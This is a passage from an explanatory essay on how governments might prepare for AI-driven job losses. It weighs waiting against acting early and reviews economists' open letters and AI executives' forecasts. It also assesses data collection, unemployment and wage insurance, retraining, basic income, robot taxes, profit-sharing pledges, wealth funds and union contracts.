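With the same illustrative values, a measure that costs 2 needs a probability above 20%, and one that costs 0.5 needs a probability above 5%. Someone who distrusts every survey might still accept that the chance is above 5%. If b is at least as large as C, the measure is worth starting at any probability above zero. Such no-regret measures resemble the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for extinction risk, which help "even if the risk is negligible".

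They also warn about calculations like this one, because a large enough L can justify almost anything. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it outweighs any cost. This danger is smaller for lost wages, which can't exceed what people would have earned.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be better than acting now, even when acting now passes the test. If a measure costs 2 and the HLMI and FAOL means are equally likely to be right, starting now has an expected gain of (3.47 + 1.23) / 2 − 2, or 0.35. A government that waits until it knows which mean is right, and adopts the measure only if it is the HLMI mean, has an expected gain of (3.47 − 2) / 2, or about 0.74.

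But that assumes the delay does no harm. If waiting reduces s from 0.2 to 0.15, its expected gain falls to 0.30, and starting now is better.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, thinks governments can wait. In a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, he argued that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, that AI has barely affected the employment statistics, and that governments can deal with problems if and when they appear. He compared this approach with airline safety, which improved as people found problems and fixed them.

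Waiting for a warning before preparing works if the warning comes early enough to finish the preparation. A government that sees mass layoffs coming three years ahead can delay any policy it can set up in two. But Anton Korinek argued in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

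Governments also need to learn something while they wait, and current measurements are not very good. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of AI exposure (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). The measures differed most for the jobs that people most want to flag as at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers.

Losses that are hard to reverse strengthen the case for acting early. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), worries that the economy could get stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. But policies can be hard to reverse too. Cochrane blames vague fears for holding back nuclear power for a generation. If a policy slows AI down, its harms include the medicines and cheaper goods that people get later or never. Collecting better employment statistics does no comparable harm.

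### Planning without a single probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. His report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is about AI catastrophes, but the method would work for labor as well. Imagine a die with six sides, of which you have seen three. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn separates three quantities:

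- Belief, the strength of the evidence in favor, is 1/6, because you know of one star.
- Plausibility, what remains after the evidence against, is 4/6, because all three unseen sides could have stars.
- The probability is 1/3 if you assume that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones.

Two experts can give the same probability even if one knows much less than the other. Lohn divides an expert's view into evidence for an outcome, evidence against it, and ignorance, and calculates the probability from the first two. Plausibility is the evidence for the outcome plus the ignorance. If two experts both give full automation of labor (FAOL) a 12.3% probability, one might have no ignorance, with 0.123 for and 0.877 against, so Plausibility is also 12.3%. The other might have 0.01 for, 0.071 against and the rest ignorance, which makes Plausibility about 93%. The second expert's forecast gives a government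 much less information about what to expect. AI Impacts asked only for probabilities, so we can't tell how much ignorance lay behind its respondents' answers.

Lohn admits that different rules for combining experts' views can give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that people may judge evidence no more accurately than they judge probabilities. Plausibility is also a problem for policy because an outcome gets a high Plausibility merely when little is known about it, so a government that acted on this measure would have to prepare for almost everything.

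A familiar method is to plan for several scenarios without estimating the probability of each. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a larger share of income going to capital. Planners can then look for measures that do reasonably well in all of them. They still have to choose which scenarios to include, and leaving one out is much like giving it a probability of zero.

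### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham published an open letter called "We Must Act Now". According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the total was approaching 2,000, Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signers ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right.

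The letter is four sentences long, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The signers write that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years. They think this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, greatly raising living standards but also displacing jobs on a large scale. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the problem now and build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans".

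The signers think p is well above zero and L is large. They don't propose a specific policy, so nobody can estimate C or s. The signatures show that many leading economists take the possibility seriously, but not that any particular policy is worth its cost.

The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign for this reason, as he explains in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* (2026). He also thinks steering is impossible, because inventors can't know whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt, for example, could not have predicted most uses of the steam engine. Cochrane similarly objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing".

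Daron Acemoglu, who helped revise the letter, defends steering. According to Axios, he wrote on X that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". If he is right, companies are already steering AI in a direction that is bad for workers. That answers people who think AI will go unsteered unless government steers it, but it doesn't answer Smith's point that nobody knows how to steer AI.

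Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, avoids this dispute in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026) by replacing the call for steering with a call to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". A reader objected that institutions may be unable to catch up with AI once they let it get ahead, but that is a reason to build the capabilities early, which McAfee also wants. His version is easier to justify than the original because readiness costs much less than redirecting an industry and does not require anyone to predict which inventions will help workers.

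### What the heads of AI companies want

Dario Amodei's forecasts have changed several times, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. In May 2025, Amodei said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. In May 2026, he was more optimistic, suggesting that if AI did 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. A month later, he wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts.

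He asks governments to track job losses more closely, encourage employers to keep workers, and prepare long-term income support in case the demand for labor falls permanently. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out responses for unemployment at about 5%, at about 10%, and at unprecedented levels. The company also commits $350 million to policy research and a fellowship program.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant effect on the US labor market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. In September the company published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. Output rises in all of them, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*, but knowledge workers could face flat wages or lose their jobs if automation is fast. The headline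 figure in Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) comes from these scenarios. McCrory and Amodei could both be right, because severe job losses could come within five years even if unemployment barely rises in the first.

Tawil also places Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who expect AI to do many work tasks reliably within five to ten years and doubt that new jobs will make up for those lost. More recently, Altman and Amodei have put more emphasis on productivity and new opportunities. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that linked this change to their companies' planned share offerings, but this is weak, second-hand evidence of their motives.

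Commercial interest can push these forecasts in either direction. Saying that AI can replace junior staff helps sell it to employers, but predicting mass unemployment invites regulation. Amodei has also suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income, which would cost Anthropic money. Korinek is not fully independent either, since he is on leave at Anthropic. The safest approach is to give the executives' dates little weight and judge each measure they propose by its benefits and drawbacks.

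### If nobody needs human labor

Some AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people want, think the worst loss would be political. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Companies need workers, who can strike or leave. If machines can do all of this work, governments and companies can neglect people and lose little by it.

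This can happen without any AI system rebelling, because each employer and ministry picks the cheaper option, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors. The owners of AI then have more money to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder for everyone else to reverse. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens' work, and many give citizens little say in government.

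The main objection is that people can have power without working. Pensioners vote, own shares and do well in many democracies. If AI systems reliably follow instructions, citizens could also use them to notice what is happening and organize against it. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could still defeat these efforts, since a country that protects its people at the expense of growth may lose ground to one that doesn't.

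Pensioners are weaker evidence for the objection than Norway, because they live in countries that still depend on workers, and most of them have working relatives. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil. If that order matters, people would be wise to secure their share of the income from AI while employers and governments still need their work.

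## Which welfare, tax, education and bargaining measures are worth starting now

A measure is a good candidate for starting now if it is worth having even if full automation never happens, takes too long to build during a crisis, and leaves later governments free to change course. The table gives rough answers for the United States, and its build times are estimates.

| Measure | Worth having without full automation? | Time to build | Can a later government undo it? |
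|---|---|---|---|
| Better labor data | Yes | 1–2 years | Easily |
| Modern unemployment insurance | Yes | Several years | Yes, but it would have little reason to |
| Wage insurance | Probably | 1–2 years | Yes, if it has an end date |
| Short job training | Yes, if employers are involved | Months to 2 years | Easily |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Disputed | Months for payments, years for new taxes | With difficulty |
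| Robot tax | Probably not | 1–3 years | Yes, but not the lost investment |
| Windfall Clause | Costs little either way | Months to sign | Firms may undo it themselves |
| Public wealth fund | Depends on its management | Decades to grow | With difficulty |

### Data, insurance and triggers

Collecting better data is the cheapest of these measures. Governments count jobs well but barely track which employers use AI and what then happens to their staff. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) calls for AI companies and employers to report on both, and for a small government unit to watch for early signs of trouble. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report AI-related layoffs. Employers may blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, though, because investors would rather hear about AI than about weak sales.

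Unemployment insurance takes longer to fix. Many states run it on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic. A state that starts replacing its system when layoffs begin will finish too late. The layoffs may also come all at once. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research that up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions, when ordinary claims are also rising.

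Unemployment benefits usually last about six months, which may be too short for someone whose occupation is disappearing. Longer benefits can weaken the incentive to look for work, but Anthropic cites evidence that extensions during the Great Recession and the pandemic did so only slightly. So it makes sense to lengthen benefits when jobs are scarce. This still wouldn't help most young people looking for a first job, because they have no work record to base a claim on.

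Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. Under the former federal program for workers displaced by trade, people aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000 would get $4,000 a year. Dynan and colleagues report that eligible workers found jobs sooner and that their long-run earnings were not notably different. Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

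The US wage insurance program lapsed for anyone who lost a job after June 2022. Congress could revive it fairly quickly but would have to decide who qualifies. Proving that AI caused a particular layoff is harder than proving that imports did, so Dynan and colleagues suggest using broader signs, such as mass layoffs or a shrinking occupation. Robert Litan proposes an alternative, with cost estimates, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. No version of wage insurance helps people who can't find a new job.

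A trigger lets a legislature agree on a policy now and pay for it only if conditions get bad. The United States has had one since 1970, when Congress created a program that extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. The program often starts late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Triggers can also raise money. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes a tax on corporate equity that an index of job disruption would trigger.

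Anthropic's main indicator for triggering policy is the unemployment rate, with stronger measures at about 10%. But when economists forecast the effects of rapid AI progress for Karger and colleagues, they expected unemployment to reach only 6% even as millions of people left the labor force, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Unemployment in that forecast would not reach a 10% trigger. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages before employment. Anthropic also recommends watching wages and labor force participation, and a trigger could be based on them. Participation among people aged 25 to 54 would work better than the overall rate, which falls as the population ages.

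### Retraining and education

Retraining has the most support among economists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 71.8% of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues favored a program for unemployed people leaving jobs at high risk of automation. If AI progress is rapid, the respondents expected the program to raise labor force participation by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people. They also expected participation to fall by 3.5 points by 2030 in that scenario, so retraining would make up less than a third of the loss. They gave the program a 10% chance of becoming law.

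The evidence on whether retraining works is mixed. Dynan and colleagues cite reviews that found few large, lasting gains from general government programs. But programs that train people for particular industries with strong local demand have raised earnings substantially and persistently. These programs screen applicants, so the people they turn away might gain less. Training under the trade program also raised earnings, but the effect faded within ten years, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

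Short courses that people can repeat are therefore a better investment than long ones. They also depend less on forecasts. Call-center workers who were told in 2022 to spend years learning to program would have been training for one of the occupations most exposed to AI. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies on training and employment services, so it has room to expand them.

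A child who starts school in 2026 will probably look for a first full-time job around 2040 or later, and nobody knows which occupations will have openings then. Teaching children reading and mathematics and giving them practice at learning new things is safer than preparing them for a particular occupation.

The shortage of first jobs is more urgent. Employers can afford to train junior staff partly because juniors do useful routine work while they learn. If AI does that work, training costs the employer more, and the trained worker may still leave for a competitor. Firms deciding separately will therefore offer too few junior positions. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could encourage or subsidize coordination among employers. Subsidizing junior positions would be more direct, and it would be easy to end, but the government would have to avoid paying for hires firms would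 have made anyway.

Anthropic warns that some measures that help during a temporary shock could do harm if demand for labor falls permanently, because they tie income more closely to having a job. That is a good reason to give job subsidies an end date.

### Universal basic income

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, centered his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen. He proposed it because he expected automation to eliminate the jobs of truck drivers, retail workers and many others. For roughly 250 million adults, the gross cost would be about $3 trillion a year. Yang planned to cover part of this with a 10% value-added tax, which businesses collect at each stage of production and mostly pass on to customers. His campaign expected the tax to raise about $800 billion. People receiving certain benefits would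 have had to choose between those and the new payment. Yang has continued to argue for a basic income, citing progress in AI.

The gross cost of UBI overstates the burden, because most people would both receive the money and pay the tax. If businesses passed the full 10% value-added tax on to customers, anyone spending less than $120,000 a year would come out ahead. But that tax would cover only about a quarter of the cost, and the other taxes or spending cuts needed to cover the rest would change who gains. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. If UBI replaced existing benefits, it would move money away from many poor, elderly and disabled people.

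Economists in the Karger survey expected UBI to lower labor force participation by two percentage points. *Right on Time*, from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, counts more than 250 US pilots of regular cash payments in the past decade. In one of the largest, OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who got $50 a month. Pilots like this can't show how people would respond to a permanent payment, or to the taxes needed to fund it for everyone. If there are too few jobs, it matters much less that some people choose not to work.

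A negative income tax is a cheaper version. Suppose it pays $12,000 to someone with no earnings and reduces the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 would receive $7,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached $24,000. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, compares 24 measures and recommends a negative income tax as the central measure in a "least regret" strategy. Its ranking comes from an automated evaluation by software agents, so it is weaker evidence than a trial with real people.

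Full UBI is hard to justify on the forecasts alone, because it would cost so much if they are wrong. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that some form of it may still become necessary under full or near-full automation, and suggests linking payments to output so that they don't become trivial as the economy grows. A government can prepare for that now, without paying anyone yet, by making sure it can reach everyone quickly. In 2020 the US Treasury began sending pandemic payments within about three weeks, but many poor people who didn't file tax returns waited much longer. Fixing that delay would help in any recession.

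### Taxing robots

Governments that rely on taxing wages could run short of money just as more people need help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show how this works with a simple model. The largest share of output that a tax on wages can raise is:

maximum revenue / output = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labor's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when their after-tax pay falls. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when labor's share is 60%, but only 9.5% when it is 10%. US taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of GDP, and no wage tax could raise that much once labor's share fell below about 29%. Revenue might still rise in dollars if output grew fast enough, but it would be a smaller share of the economy.

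Two papers support a small, temporary robot tax to protect people in mid-career, but they don't support relying on one to replace taxes on wages. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) found that a robot tax can be worthwhile while people who trained for routine jobs are still working, because it supports their wages and they can no longer easily switch occupations. Once they retire, the best tax is zero. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) estimated that the best rate is between 1% and 3.7%, and found that it may fall as automation advances.

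*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a stronger case for taxing automation. Workers who are replaced have less to spend, but the firm that replaced them bears only a small part of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group. In the paper's model, only a tax on automation fully corrects this. Retraining helps partly, while universal basic income gives people money but doesn't change firms' incentive to automate. The argument depends on spending staying low, but central banks can often offset weak spending by cutting interest rates.

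A legislature would also have to define a robot. A self-checkout machine replaces cashiers, and a spreadsheet replaces clerks, but few people would call a spreadsheet a robot. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI use at the point of sale instead. Tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether the AI replaced a worker or helped a student with an essay. There is also no sale to tax when a company runs its own model. OpenAI has also called for a tax on automated labor and higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. In the Karger survey, 45.9% of economists opposed a tax on computing power.

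A simpler reform is to stop taxing machines more lightly than workers. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that the tax on returns from new equipment will be about 6%, while payroll taxes add roughly 15% to the cost of employing someone. Narrowing this gap doesn't require defining a robot, and it might be worthwhile even without advanced AI. The main drawback is that higher taxes on equipment discourage investment.

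For an economy with little human labor, Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing consumption, because taxing the returns on savings discourages people from saving. A consumption tax also reaches people who live on existing wealth. Replacing all current US taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%, which would tempt many people to evade the tax. If evasion keeps the rate too low, they accept some tax on capital income. The United States has no national value-added tax, so designing one early would save time even if Congress didn't adopt it.

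### The Windfall Clause and public wealth funds

AI companies could also promise to share their profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *The Windfall Clause*. A firm signs a commitment, before anyone knows who will succeed, to donate part of any extraordinary profits. The share rises with the firm's profits relative to world output, as in their illustrative schedule:

| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share donated |
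|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion. A firm with a profit of $200 billion owes nothing on the first $100 billion and 1% of the rest, or $1 billion. A firm with a profit of $3 trillion owes 1% of $900 billion plus 20% of $2 trillion, or $409 billion. Divided among eight billion people, that donation would be about $51 each. The clause would have to cover several firms of that size, or much larger ones, before it could replace many people's wages.

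The clause costs little unless the forecasts come true, so it easily passes the first test. The main problem is that it would be hard to enforce. A firm could move its profits to a company that never signed, and one earning several percent of world output would have great influence over the governments meant to enforce its promise. OpenAI's history is discouraging. It once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its nonprofit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received a large shareholding instead.

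A public wealth fund gives people a stronger legal claim than a tax does because it owns shares. Companies have many ways to avoid taxes, but they can't easily avoid paying the fund without depriving their other shareholders. Politicians would also find it harder to give up the shares than to cut a tax rate. That protects the public if the owners of AI gain political power, but it makes a badly designed fund harder to fix. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the gain from AI could go to private companies before the fund can buy their shares.

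The fund's main problem is how large it would have to be. To pay for Yang's $3 trillion a year from a 4% return, it would need $75 trillion, more than twice the annual output of the United States. The new federal accounts for children, sometimes called Trump Accounts, are tiny by comparison. The government puts in $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028, which would grow to about $2,400 by age 18 at a 5% real return. Anthropic wants to extend such accounts to working-age adults and let AI companies contribute shares. Starting early helps because returns compound, but small deposits can't replace a salary.

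### What people support

The public supports a job guarantee much more than economists do. In the Karger survey, 57.1% of the public favored one, compared with 13.7% of economists. The gap was smaller for universal basic income, which 47.9% of the public and 37.4% of economists supported. US adults were also more likely than AI experts to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (64% compared with 39%), according to an April 2025 Pew Research Center report.

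In another survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, 12,000 Americans were asked to imagine robots that could do almost any job better and more cheaply. Two thirds thought this would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should then get an income, 39% chose a public jobs program and 31% chose UBI. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would suit such a program better than construction, which now needs more skill and equipment than it did in the 1930s. A permanent job guarantee would be hard to withdraw, but a city could run a small trial.

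Policy researchers broadly agree on preparing before the extent of job losses is clear. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty is "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* groups its proposals into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Jacobs and Imas (2026) wrote *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute with the same title as the paper above. They judge eleven policies partly by how well each would last across different scenarios. They also consider whether each policy preserves people's agency and democratic power, which a comparison based only on income would miss.

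The disagreement is about how broad the measures should be. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts uneven effects and recommends targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping ones. The DeepMind paper's negative income tax would cover anyone with a low income. Targeting costs less if AI affects a few occupations at a time, but it becomes unworkable if AI affects most occupations at once.

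### What governments and unions have done

The US government has known about the cheaper options for a decade. In December 2016 the Obama White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which recommended more training, stronger unemployment insurance and wage insurance. Three months later Steven Mnuchin, the new Treasury secretary, said job losses from AI were 50 to 100 years away. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Labor Department to study whether existing programs could support workers displaced by AI. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

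*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, mainly aims to speed up AI development and adoption. It also calls for a research hub to study AI's effects on the labor market, and for using existing funds to retrain displaced workers. In July 2026 federal Pell grants, which help low-income students pay for college, became available for job training courses as short as eight weeks. The children's accounts opened to contributions that month. Congress passed both changes in 2025 without making them depend on AI, but they are still useful preparation for it. Wage insurance, which the Obama report recommended, is weaker than it was in 2016.

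Some unions have negotiated protections of their own, and the details vary a great deal:

- **Screenwriters.** The 2023 Hollywood contract prevented studios from using AI text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. It did not ban AI from studios. A separate rule on the minimum number of writers for many television series protected jobs more directly.
- **Actors.** Under their 2023 contract, studios needed an actor's consent to create and use a digital replica, and had to pay for it. They could still use entirely synthetic performers, but had to notify the union and bargain over it. Video game performers won similar rules on replicas in 2025.
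- **Dockworkers.** The contract for East and Gulf Coast ports, which runs until 2030, bans equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers can still introduce partly automated equipment if they meet conditions on staffing.
- **Las Vegas hospitality workers.** Their 2023 contracts with large casinos provide $2,000 in severance for each year worked if technology eliminates someone's job.

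These contracts expire after a few years, so the two sides can revise them as they learn more about AI. But only about a tenth of US workers belong to a union, and a rule that makes one employer keep its staff may help a non-union competitor. Unions would also lose bargaining power if employers no longer needed their members, so severance like that in Las Vegas is worth negotiating early. A worker with 15 years of service would then be owed $30,000 even if a strike no longer had any effect.
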